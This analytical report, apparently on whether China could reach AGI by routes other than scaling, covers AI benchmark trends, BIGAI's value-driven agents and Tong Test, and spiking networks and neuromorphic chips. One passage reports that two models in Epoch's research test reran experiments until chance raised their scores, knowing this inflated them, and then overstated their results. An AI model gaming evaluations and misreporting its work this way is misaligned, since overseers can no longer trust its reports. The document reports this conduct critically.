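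According to *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), the best result rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase.

Even forecasters who expected rapid progress have guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March she thought this much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had more than doubled the record set by a model released two and a half months earlier.

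The exact figures are not very reliable. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Much of the curve's early jump from 4 minutes to 40 falls within that range, so it took less improvement than it seems. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours lies outside that range, so it is harder to discount.

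A different kind of test gives the same impression. For the pilot study in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's later model Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. METR's quarterly review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

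AI has also progressed outside mathematics and code. AI systems now forecast world events about as accurately as professional forecasters. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The work included designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two models met 65% of the standards that the group sets for its own staff. In an earlier, smaller trial, AI had failed every task that an Epoch researcher took from his own job.

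### Where the models still fail

In October 2026 Epoch published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a test of whether models can invent a new method of training AI. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper describing that technique and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time to devise, test and improve a method.

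Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of its gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much the model's method slowed training. Even that small gain seemed to come from methods the model already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as fishing. Their reports then overstated how good and how original the results were. Newer models that had probably learned of the human method in training did better but still could not fully match it, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

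This partly supports Zheng's complaint about errors. He said that models do not know when they are wrong, but both of these models wrote in their working notes that the reruns would inflate their scores. The test is a very demanding measure of general intelligence, because the benchmark was a published success and many human researchers with the same time and chips would also have fallen short. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast.

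Other tests of research ability gave similar results. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally studied the questions rejected both resulting papers. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) gave five models 12 hours each on 25 machine-learning research problems, and all five fell below the target.

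Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks also overstate how well models do ordinary work. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than in a test and AI can complete only much shorter ones. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. This is good evidence against predictions of imminent superintelligence, but it doesn't show that progress has stalled, because the forecasts were very steep and task length still grew.

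### What would count as a stall

People use "stall" to mean at least three different things: a financial collapse, an end to capability gains, or smaller returns from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The overtaking argument depends on an end to capability gains, but its supporters often cite evidence for one of the others.

In July 2026, Zhu predicted a financial collapse. Li had raised the possibility eighteen months earlier, citing investors' estimate of a $600 billion gap between what companies were spending on AI infrastructure and the revenue they could expect. He thought the industry would have to get through a trough after the bubble burst, but he expected revenue to far exceed $600 billion in the long run.

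A crash would slow scaling, because developers would have less money for chips. It would also reduce one of the main American advantages, and might do less harm to a state-funded laboratory. But a crash would not show that language models had reached a technical limit, because investors can lose fortunes on a technology that works, as they did on internet companies in 2000.

Gains in capability showed no sign of ending by December 2026, though they could still end later. They are also uneven. The evidence for them is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a model's answers and the model can train using those checks. It is much weaker for physical work and for learning continually from experience, the gaps that Tang and Huang care about most.

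The critics' case is strongest on pretraining. In January 2025 Li said that gains from it were slowing, and quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the industry had nearly run out of usable new data. Tang made a similar point a year later, saying that the gains from scaling were becoming expensive.

The critics' best reply to the recent results is that developers did more than make models bigger. They also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, let models reason at length before answering, and gave them tools such as programs that run and check code. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that much of the recent advance probably came from tools like these, and sees it as a victory for neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules and logic. He adds that METR's measure requires success only half the time, although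 he grants that the curve for 80% success has the same general shape at a lower level.

The Riemann proof partly fits his account. Lean is the kind of symbolic tool he means, and without it nobody could have trusted 17 million lines of argument so soon. But Lean can only reject bad steps, so Claude and Alpöge had to come up with the steps of the proof.

If Marcus is right, the prediction that larger models alone would not be enough has held up well. Even on this account, though, developers found ways around the weaknesses of 2023 without leaving the large-model route. Hannas and colleagues had judged in January 2025 that such techniques improved the models but left them without a core "reasoning engine", yet the models went on to prove theorems. The additions also use a great deal of computing power, since the models practise on many problems and think for hours. Li had already noted that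 developers could scale the computation a model uses while answering, as well as its size. American companies lead in this kind of scaling too, again because they have more chips.

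## The cognitive route: agents with built-in values and causal reasoning

If scaling did stall, AGI would have to come from some other method. The leading Chinese attempt to build it from a designed cognitive architecture is Zhu Songchun's programme at BIGAI. According to BIGAI's 2026 brochure, Zhu returned to China in September 2020 after 28 years in the United States and set up the institute with help from the city of Beijing and the national ministries of science and education. CSET reports that the institute recruited about 30 leading scientists who had trained at American and British universities. Zhu told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite.

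BIGAI is one of many Chinese groups working on problems related to AGI. CSET surveyed 850 Chinese papers on such problems from 2018 to 2022 and found that BIGAI researchers contributed to 39, compared with 153 for Peking University. The institute opened in the middle of that period and works closely with Peking and Tsinghua universities, so the count probably understates its influence.

### Small data, big tasks

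Zhu calls his method "small data, big tasks" (小数据、大任务) and contrasts it with the "big data, small tasks" of language models. Hannas and colleagues explain that the big data are a language model's training text and the small task is predicting the next word. "Small" refers to the training task, not to what the trained model can do. A big task, such as looking after a household, requires sight, movement, planning and an understanding of other people at the same time. Zhu wants an agent to learn such tasks from limited experience, as a child does.

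Zhu compares language models to parrots, which can mimic many words, and AGI to a crow, which pursues its own goals in the real world. Because the crow acts on what it wants, he calls his agents "value-driven" and language models "data-driven".

This route needs little data only in the sense that nobody has to collect the data beforehand. BIGAI trains agents in a simulator, and *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulator can run dozens of copies of a scene at once so that an agent gathers experience faster. Generating that experience takes computing power. The researchers tested the parallel copies on a single workstation, so the computing needed has been modest so far, but nobody knows how much practice an agent would need to reach adult ability. If it needs a great deal, an advantage in chips would matter on this route as well.

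### The CUV framework

Zhu's team describes any agent by three components. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by treating an agent as a point in a joint space (C, U, V).

- C is the cognitive architecture: the modules of the agent's mind, each of them a mathematical function, and the connections between them.
- U is a set of "potential functions", which represent the agent's grasp of how the physical and social world works and its ability to act there.
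- V is a set of "value functions", which rank states of the world by how much the agent prefers them and so give it motives.

Two agents with the same abilities but different values occupy different points in the space, and an agent moves through it as it learns. BIGAI's brochure also calls V the "heart" (心) and U the "principle" (理), two terms from Confucian philosophy, and says that the heart should drive the principle.

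In reinforcement learning, "value" means the total reward an agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following its current strategy. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, for something that doesn't depend on the task, such as a preference for tidiness over mess or cooperation over competition.

They also define a task mathematically:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, 2, …, k}

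Here s is a complete state of the environment, each f_i measures one feature of it, and t_i is the value that feature must have. So φ is the set of all states that have the required values for the k features that matter, whatever their other differences. A task is a move from any state in the initial set to any state in the target set. The definition uses sets of states, rather than single states, because a real room is never in exactly the same state twice.

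In one of the paper's examples, an agent with no instructions sees a cup dangerously close to the edge of a table. In the framework's terms, it would get from seeing the cup to moving it as follows.

1. The agent turns what it sees into a "parse graph", a diagram of the objects in the room and their relations in space, time and cause. It also keeps track of "fluents", the quantities that can change, such as the cup's distance from the edge.
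2. Its causal knowledge, part of U, predicts that a passing elbow could knock the cup off and that the cup would break.
3. Its value functions, V, rank a room with a broken cup well below one with the cup standing safely in the middle of the table.
4. The gap between the two becomes a task. Let f_1 be 1 if the cup is at least 20 centimetres from every edge and 0 otherwise, and let f_2 be 1 if the cup is upright. The room starts with f_1 = 0 and f_2 = 1, and the target set contains every state in which both equal 1.
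5. The agent splits the task into smaller ones (reach, grasp, lift, put down), carries them out and checks the result.

Peng and colleagues call this sequence the value-causality-behaviour chain. Their simplest example is a hungry monkey that sees bananas two metres up. Its hunger gives it the goal of getting the bananas, and gravity stops it from jumping that high, so it climbs the tree.

The agent sets its own task in the sense that nobody asked it to do this one, but its designers decided that it should care about safety, or how it would learn to care about it. The chain also fails if any part of it is wrong. Peng and colleagues ask what a household agent would do with a hundred-dollar bill on the floor. An agent that valued tidiness but knew nothing about money would throw the bill away.

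The framework describes agents clearly, but its generality limits what it can prove about routes to AGI. An assistant built on a language model also has modules, knowledge and preferences from its training, so it could have a place in the same space. To set its agents apart, BIGAI would need evidence that explicit values and causal models make them more capable, which the notation cannot provide.

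### The Tong Test

BIGAI designed its own test, the Tong test, to provide such evidence. The name comes from 通 (*tong*), the first character of the Chinese word for "general". Peng and colleagues argue that no fixed list of problems can establish generality, because if 100 tasks are too few, 101 are too. They propose instead to put an agent in a simulated home with objects and people, and to generate new scenes each time so that it cannot memorise the answers. Human testers can join through virtual reality.

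The test measures five abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, movement, and learning. Each has five levels, which the designers based on the milestones of infant development, the judgement of AI experts and how AI has developed. A sixth dimension, values, also has five levels, which range from physical survival through emotional and social needs to the good of the group. The examiners test values by giving the agent no instructions and watching what it chooses to do, as with the cup.

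An agent receives six scores, one for each dimension. Each score is the highest level of task that the agent can complete in that dimension. Clearing a messy table, for instance, might require vision at level 2, movement at 3, reasoning at 3 and values at 2. If a model lacks one of the abilities, the platform supplies it from a built-in library, so the final scores may partly reflect the platform's abilities rather than the model's.

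*The Tong Test* appeared in the journal *Engineering* as a "perspective", a category for arguments and proposals, and contains no test results. The NESS (2023), a sceptics' blog, observed that the paper describes features an AGI should have and isn't exactly a test that someone could run. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, Ben Goertzel said the proposal looked "fairly reasonable" but measured human-like AGI rather than AGI in general. He doubted that any single pass-or-fail test would be meaningful for either.

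A more serious problem is that BIGAI wrote the standard, built the platform and the agent, and announced the score. AI companies also test their own models, but other people wrote many of the tests, and outsiders can repeat them. BIGAI's designers know which behaviour the values dimension rewards and can write the same preferences into the agent. An agent designed to like tidiness will tidy up, which shows that its value function works but is little evidence of understanding.

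An outside laboratory could remedy this by choosing the scenes and giving them to BIGAI's agent, agents built on language models, and real children. BIGAI has made such a test somewhat easier by publishing its simulator's source code.

### Tongtong, from three years old to six

The agent is Tongtong (通通), a simulated little girl. In its first public demonstration, in January 2024, Tongtong straightened a picture frame, fetched a stool and wiped up spilled milk, according to the South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*. BIGAI said that this behaviour matched that of a child of three or four. The age was based on BIGAI's own rating standard and the Tong Test, according to the Beijing Municipal Government (2024). That April, Zhu told China Daily that Tongtong had a complete mind and value system like those of a three- or four-year-old.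 The agent ran on the institute's own operating system, TongOS 2.0, and programming language, TongPL 2.0.

These are sensible first demonstrations of an agent that acts without instructions, but they took place in a virtual home. A simulator can supply the exact identity and position of each object, and BIGAI's simulator makes this kind of data available to developers. A robot in a real kitchen has to work these out from camera images, so wiping up simulated milk is a much smaller achievement unless the agent did it from images alone.

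By 2025 the claimed age had risen. *Civilization in the making*, a feature published in *Science* that September, describes Tongtong as having grown from a curious three-year-old into a more self-assured six-year-old who can negotiate for better outcomes. The brochure puts Tongtong's intelligence at the level of a child of five or six "after a large number of comparative tests", but gives no scores and does not name the children or systems in the comparison. A diagram in the brochure divides early childhood into five age bands, the last running from 48 to 72 months. If the bands correspond to the test's five levels, Tongtong is already in the top one, and the test could not measure ability beyond that of a six-year-old.

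Measuring an agent's ability by a child's age is also misleading. An agent that matches five-year-olds on selected household tasks may not have their other abilities, such as climbing an unfamiliar staircase, inventing a game, telling a lie or learning a second language from the neighbours. Zhu's own group made the same objection about GPT-4, arguing that its high marks in human exams did not show human understanding.

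Version 3.0 debuted on 29 March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. Smartotics' *TongTong 3.0* (2026), a summary of a Chinese news report, refers to "unprecedented capabilities" in spatial, cognitive and social intelligence but gives no measurements. According to BIGAI's brochure, the forum also honoured "Tong Brain" (通脑), software meant to make decisions for robots and control their movement.

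The brochure also claims practical uses in more than 20 industries, including a learning service for over 1.48 million users at China Telecom and a tool that helps teachers prepare lessons in more than 100 schools. If the figures are right, BIGAI has useful products, but none of them requires general intelligence, and companies sell similar ones built on language models.

### The articles in *Science*

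BIGAI cites coverage in *Science* as a sign of recognition. "AI gets a mind of its own", published on 28 March 2025, is not a research paper, though the journal's name suggests peer review. It has no methods, data or test results, and its account of Tongtong comes from Zhu. On BIGAI's website, the Chinese version ends with a note that the article was supported by BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, both of which Zhu heads, but the English version beneath it has no such note. "Supported" most likely means that the two institutes paid for this coverage of their own work.

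*Civilization in the making* is also promotion rather than peer-reviewed research. It quotes Zhu and one of his collaborators, and its subtitle credits Peking University's AI institute in Wuhan, where Zhu is chief scientist, with leading "provocative AI experiments". Who paid for it is less clear, because the copy on the university's website does not mention sponsorship. The Chinese headline above that copy says that *Science* has reported an AGI breakthrough by a Chinese team.

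Some readers have taken the coverage at face value. Picciano reposted the March article on an academic blog as an ordinary feature, under the title *DeepSeek Creates Tong Tong*, and called it an important step forward in AI. The title wrongly credits Tongtong to DeepSeek, probably because the article opens with that company's chatbot.

### Large models inside the alternative

BIGAI says that Tongtong combines neural networks, probabilistic reasoning and symbolic logic, and that it surpasses large models in learning efficiency, autonomy and explainability. The claim is plausible for explainability, since engineers can read a rule or a value function more easily than billions of parameters. The obvious evidence for learning efficiency and autonomy would be a test on which Tongtong outscored a leading language model, but the brochure, the Tong Test paper and the two *Science* features contain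 no such result.

The brochure does claim that a different system, LEO-VL, leads a shared benchmark for answering questions about three-dimensional scenes. But LEO-VL, which the brochure lists under a robotics start-up in BIGAI's circle, is a vision-language model. Such models combine language processing with visual input, so LEO-VL's success is another success for large models.

BIGAI does not specify which neural networks Tongtong contains, so it is unclear whether they include a language model. The institute does use language models elsewhere. In its simulator, fixed rules and language models together control the background characters, and models that process both images and text make the higher-level decisions of simulated pedestrians. The household tests in *TongSIM* evaluate language models of this kind as agents. Zhu co-authored the paper, whose introduction credits language models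 with revolutionising the understanding of AI.

The same paper reports a rare measured result for household work in BIGAI's virtual rooms. Sun and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning method to train an agent to find and clear paper balls scattered through several furnished rooms. The agent succeeded in 60% of trials, while people succeeded every time. It got stuck among the furniture and had trouble moving from one room to the next. The agent was a simple baseline, not Tongtong, so its failures are not evidence against Tongtong's abilities. They do show that tidying up can be hard even in simulation. A useful report on Tongtong would also include a task, a success rate and a human comparison.

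Zhu's related project in Wuhan also suggests a mixed approach. Its Large Social Simulator, launched in October 2024, models a district of 1.18 million people and gives each simulated citizen, company and government body its own C, U and V. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes this as supplementing big static models with dynamic agents, and says that large statistical models may be one component of other routes to AGI.

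The businesses around BIGAI seem to expect large models to remain in use. The brochure promotes a chip designed for AGI, with special circuits for causal inference. The chip is also meant to run transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and to work especially well with very large models.

Combining the approaches is sensible engineering, but it weakens the case for overtaking, because the leading language-model companies would keep much of their advantage if cognitive agents also relied on a language model. Those companies could also add explicit values and causal models to their own systems. To overtake by another route, BIGAI would have to show that its architecture works without a large model, or that its additions are hard to copy.

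### Built-in values and the Chinese state

Regardless of its performance, the programme may appeal to the Chinese government because its agents could be easier to control. Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown argue that large language models worry an authoritarian state because nobody fully understands how they work, which makes their output hard to censor reliably. Developers can only correct bad answers and hope that the correction carries over to new questions. Building values into an agent's design is meant to control its behaviour directly. Hannas and colleagues interpret Zhu as offering China's leaders a general AI, driven by "socialist Party values", that stays within safe bounds and reinforces state ideology, "potentially forever".

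Zhu's statements, as the Georgetown authors quote them, are milder. He says that people fear AI because they distrust large models, and that trust requires confidence in a system's ability and agreement with its values. He also says that a model's grasp of human values determines whether it can safely serve areas important to the economy and people's livelihoods. The Georgetown authors themselves infer the connection to Party values. *The Tong Test* suggests otherwise. It says that an AGI's actions should reflect the values of human society and not those of "specific individuals or organizations", and it calls for separate systems to restrain the agent.

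BIGAI markets its values as Chinese. Its slogan is "giving machines a heart" (为机器立心), which Caixin used in the headline of its commentary on China's strategy to win. The brochure says that Chinese ethics come closer than others to the ultimate social ethics towards which human civilisation is evolving. This marketing would suit a government that wants a national alternative to American AI, whether or not it expects the agents to enforce Party doctrine. The city's government work report has since mentioned Tongtong, and in 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council named Zhu a national model worker.

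Control over these agents is less certain than Zhu suggests. He told Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that developers could confine agents at first and widen their abilities and values step by step, as engineers did with robots. He added that people can control an agent better if they can see its architecture. That is true of the parts written as explicit rules and functions, but much less so of the neural networks inside the agent, which are as opaque as those in a chatbot. *The Tong Test* also allows an agent to acquire implicit values through training, and an official could not simply inspect and approve those.

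The state has also supported language models, even though they lack built-in values. The appeal of controllable values helps explain why BIGAI has official support, but it is not evidence that the institute's agents will become generally intelligent, or do so first.

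## The brain-inspired route: spiking networks and brain-like chips

While Zhu Songchun's team designs an agent's mind from the top down, starting with its goals, brain-inspired researchers start at the bottom, with the nerve cell. They expect computers that copy the way neurons signal to need far less energy than today's AI, and some also expect them to lead to general intelligence. These hopes are based on the human brain, which has about 100 billion neurons and nearly 1,000 trillion connections between them, called synapses, yet runs on about 20 watts, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

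The China Brain Project gives this work a national framework. Pu Muming and other neuroscientists outlined it in 2016, with basic research on cognition at its centre and two applied branches, brain disease and brain-inspired computing. Because much of the project is neuroscience and medicine, its budget is a poor guide to what China spends on AI.

### How a spiking neuron works

A unit in an ordinary neural network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on another number. A spiking neuron passes on only brief pulses, all of the same size, and is silent in between. It also keeps a trace of recent input, called the membrane potential after the voltage across a real neuron's membrane. In the model that engineers use most, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the potential loses part of its value at each time step and gains the new input:

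v(t) = λ × v(t − 1) + x(t)

Here v is the potential, x is the input, and λ is the fraction of the potential that remains from one step to the next. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its potential resets, usually to zero.

Suppose that λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and the neuron receives an input of 0.3 at every step, starting from zero:

1. 0.9 × 0 + 0.3 = 0.30
2. 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.3 = 0.57
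3. 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.3 = 0.81
4. 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.3 = 1.03, so the neuron fires.

After the reset, the neuron starts again and fires at every fourth step for as long as the input lasts. An input of 0.6 would make it fire at every second step. A steady input of 0.1 or less would be too weak to ever make it fire, because the leak would hold the potential below 1. The strength of the input thus determines the number and timing of the neuron's pulses.

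This saves work in two ways. Every spike has the value 1, so the receiving neuron adds the weight of the connection without multiplying anything. When no spike arrives, the neuron does nothing. But a computer benefits fully only if its circuits can stay idle until a spike comes, as they do in "neuromorphic" chips. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, work to a fixed clock and cannot take full advantage of the gaps between spikes.

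Spiking networks are also hard to train. A network learns by calculating how a small change in each weight would change its error. An ordinary unit's output changes slightly when its input does, but a spiking neuron's output stays at 0 until it jumps to 1, so a small change usually has no effect. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, add that in large models the leak and the reset make training unstable, and that a fixed threshold can leave many neurons silent or overactive. GPUs are fast because they do many calculations at once, but each step in a spiking network depends on the previous one.

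### SpikingBrain

Pan and colleagues dealt with these problems by removing much of what made the neuron biological. Their two SpikingBrain language models come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Li Guoqi and Xu Bo led the work. The team dropped the leak and let the threshold vary. The threshold is the average size of the activations (the numbers passing through that part of the network) divided by a constant, normally 3. In one step, the neuron divides each activation by the threshold and rounds the result to a whole number of spikes.

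For example, if the average size of the activations is 0.6, the threshold is 0.2. An activation of 1.0 becomes five spikes, and one of 0.05 becomes none. A neuromorphic chip could later spread the five spikes over time. In the team's most compact code, 5 becomes the binary number 101, which takes two spikes over three steps.

A spike in this code is a digit of a rounded number. Developers of ordinary language models also round numbers to save memory and computation, a technique called quantisation. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the team's paper on the next version, describes whole-number activations and spikes as "mathematically isomorphic", meaning that either can be converted into the other.

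The team also started from an existing model, Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba language model with 7 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, or word fragments. It converted this into one model of the same size and another with 76 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. The conversion took about 150 billion tokens of further training, which Pan and colleagues put at about 2% of what training from scratch would need. They could use so little because Alibaba had already done the initial training.

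Their biggest change was to attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. A standard language model, or transformer, compares every token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work. In SpikingBrain-7B, half of the layers compare each token with only the latest 4,000 or so. The other half use "linear attention", which keeps a running summary of fixed size. With both methods, the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

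The converted models performed worse than the originals. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in many subjects, SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.8 and the original Qwen model scored 74.2. On C-Eval, a Chinese examination, SpikingBrain-7B scored 69.8 and Qwen scored 81.6. The larger SpikingBrain has more than ten times as many parameters as the model it came from, but still scored slightly lower on all five tests the team reported. The team measured these scores before turning on the spikes, which reduced average accuracy by about another 2%.

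SpikingBrain-7B matched some older open models of its size, such as Mistral-7B. That is a respectable result for such a different attention mechanism, but it falls far short of Yicai Global's headline, *Chinese Researchers Create Brain-Inspired AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*.

### What "100 times faster" measures

The best-known claim about SpikingBrain is that it is 100 times faster. The figure compares its smaller model with Qwen2.5 on "time to first token", the delay between receiving a prompt and producing the first token of the answer. The prompt in this comparison is 4 million tokens long, or about thirty novels. The team could not run Qwen2.5 on a prompt that long, so it estimated the time from a curve fitted to results for shorter prompts.

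Someone who asks a chatbot a short question would not notice the hundredfold gain, because SpikingBrain's speed advantage shrinks as prompts get shorter. At 1 million tokens, the longest prompt on which the team timed both models, SpikingBrain was 26.5 times as fast. At 256,000 tokens, it was about seven times as fast. At 32,000 tokens, still a long document, SpikingBrain on a single chip took slightly longer than Qwen2.5 to read the text and write a short answer in one software package, and about a third less time in another.

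The spikes add nothing to this speed, because a GPU handles them as ordinary whole numbers. When Pan and colleagues tested the components separately on a smaller model, the new attention cut the time to first token at 128,000 tokens from 12.6 seconds to 4.7, while adding spikes made no difference.

The faster attention also loses details, because it relies on a summary of fixed size. In a test of finding one item hidden in 8,000 tokens of text, a model with full attention succeeded 98% of the time, while one with the mixed attention of SpikingBrain-7B succeeded 44% of the time. Pan and colleagues think that better training data can close this gap, and point to mixed-attention models from Alibaba and Moonshot that retrieve details well. Nvidia has built similar hybrids too. The technique that makes SpikingBrain fast is therefore already used in models without spikes.

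### What the spikes might save

The spikes are meant to save energy. Pan and colleagues estimate that adding an 8-bit number takes about 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). SpikingBrain-7B needed an average of 1.13 spikes per activation, so each basic operation would take about 0.034 picojoules. The usual 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so spiking would use 97.7% less energy.

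Part of the saving comes from 8-bit arithmetic, which alone reduces energy use from 1.5 picojoules to 0.23 and which ordinary language models can also use. The spikes reduce it further by a factor of about seven, assuming an ideal chip. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that real memory delivers data in blocks, so a chip may have to fetch weights it doesn't need, and that their estimate leaves out the energy used by the circuits that detect and route spikes.

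Their work on SpikingBrain2.0, released in April 2026, gives a more realistic figure. They designed a circuit for spikes and simulated it with real data from the network. It used a little over half the power of a comparable 8-bit circuit and less than a third of the area. Those savings are useful, though much smaller than the earlier estimate. The energy per answer also depends on how long the circuit runs, and it takes in the spikes for each number one step at a time.

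The new model has 5 billion parameters and is derived from another Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B. It keeps more exact attention than SpikingBrain-7B. This time the team measured both models. At 4 million tokens, the new model took 46 seconds to produce its first token, about a tenth of the 470 seconds Qwen3-4B took.

SpikingBrain2.0 averaged 66.3 on eight general tests, close to the standard Qwen3-4B's 69.6. The gap was much wider on hard problems. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the version trained to reason scored 23%, against 73% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Further training with that Qwen model as the teacher raised the score to 43%. Pan and colleagues blame a lack of similarly difficult problems in their training data.

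Other work on spiking language models followed later in the year. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) concerns a stricter limit on how often neurons fire. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) applies the kind of scaling research that guided the growth of ordinary language models to spiking ones. Both papers treat spiking as a way to build language models rather than replace them.

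### More complicated neurons

Li Guoqi has also explored the opposite approach, making each neuron more complex. *Network model with internal complexity bridges artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2024), which he and his colleagues published in *Nature Computational Science*, uses the Hodgkin–Huxley model. This model describes the flow of charged atoms through a neuron's membrane with four linked equations, while the leaky integrate-and-fire model needs only one. They showed that a network of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons can match the behaviour and performance of a larger network of the simpler neurons. The Chinese Academy of Sciences described "internal complexity" as an approach to achieving general intelligence.

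The result offers an alternative to making networks bigger, but a limited one. If a larger network of simple neurons can do the same work, complicated neurons reduce the number of units without adding a new ability, and each one takes more computation. The SpikingBrain paper, which Li co-led, says that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are too demanding for large language models, and then simplifies even the leaky neuron. Li's largest models therefore rely less on internal complexity.

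Zeng Yi, who works at the same institute, has stayed closer to biology. His group's open-source platform, BrainCog, lets researchers assemble spiking networks into models of brain functions such as perception, decision-making, movement and social understanding. It also has tools for simulating animal brains. BrainCog is a better candidate for a separate route than SpikingBrain, because its abilities do not come from a converted language model. But its demonstrations have been modest. They include recognising images, playing simple games and controlling robots in narrow tasks.

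### Brain-like computers

Tianjic, a chip from Tsinghua University, is the Chinese machine most explicitly linked to AGI. It runs spiking and ordinary neural networks side by side, and its designers presented it as a step towards AGI. In 2019 they used one to control a riderless bicycle, which kept its balance, followed a person, avoided obstacles and obeyed spoken commands. The demonstration showed that one small chip could run several kinds of network at once, but engineers had chosen the networks and assigned each one its task.

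Zhejiang University has built chips with many more neurons in its Darwin series. *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip with up to 2.35 million neurons, more than twice as many as Intel's Loihi 2 or IBM's TrueNorth. It recognised handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy, small colour photographs with 90.2% and hand gestures with 89.6%, using ordinary networks that the team had trained and then converted into spiking ones. In another test, the chip itself learned to recognise the digits, with 96% accuracy. Learning on the chip matters for AGI because a machine that learns from each new experience would overcome one of the main weaknesses of language models, although recognising digits is only a very early step towards that.

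Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *DarwinWafer*, combined 64 of these chips on a single silicon wafer. Zhejiang University then built Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong, from 15 servers with 64 chips each.

| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjic, one chip (Tsinghua) | About 40,000 | About 10 million | – | Controlling a bicycle |
| Darwin3, one chip (Zhejiang) | 2.35 million | Over 100 million | – | Recognising digits, gestures and small images |
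| DarwinWafer (Zhejiang) | 150 million | 6.4 billion | About 100 W | Simulating zebrafish and mouse brains |
| Darwin Monkey (Zhejiang) | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 W | Running a DeepSeek model; simulating animal brains |
| Hala Point (Intel) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2,600 W | Research, including video, speech and wireless signals |

Darwin Monkey has the most neurons, but neuron counts make these machines look closer to a brain than they are. It has about 45 synapses per neuron, while a person has roughly 10,000. Intel's Hala Point has about half as many neurons as Darwin Monkey but a similar number of synapses, so the two machines are closer in scale than their neuron counts suggest.

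Intel built Hala Point for Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. According to Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, the machine lets the laboratory's researchers try brain-based computing on a large scale. The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024) reports that Intel doesn't plan to sell it. The American machine is also a research instrument, and it isn't evidence that neuromorphic computers are about to replace GPUs.

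The European projects are harder to rank by size. Ma and colleagues list the German chip BrainScaleS-2 as having only 512 neurons, which it imitates physically with analogue circuits. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, has no fixed number of neurons because it simulates them in software on many small general-purpose processors. In the tests Ma and colleagues cite, SpiNNaker recognised handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, but it used a different network from Darwin3, so this is a weak comparison of the hardware.

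Simulating a brain is the most distinctive use of such machines, and in principle it could lead to general intelligence without language models. Zhu and colleagues fitted two simulated zebrafish brains on each chip and spread a simulated mouse brain over 32 chips. On a scale where 1 means the simulation matches the animal's connections perfectly, the zebrafish scored 0.90 and the mouse 0.65. A simulation also needs the right synapse strengths and the right rules for changing them, and these tests did not measure whether the simulated mouse could learn or find food.

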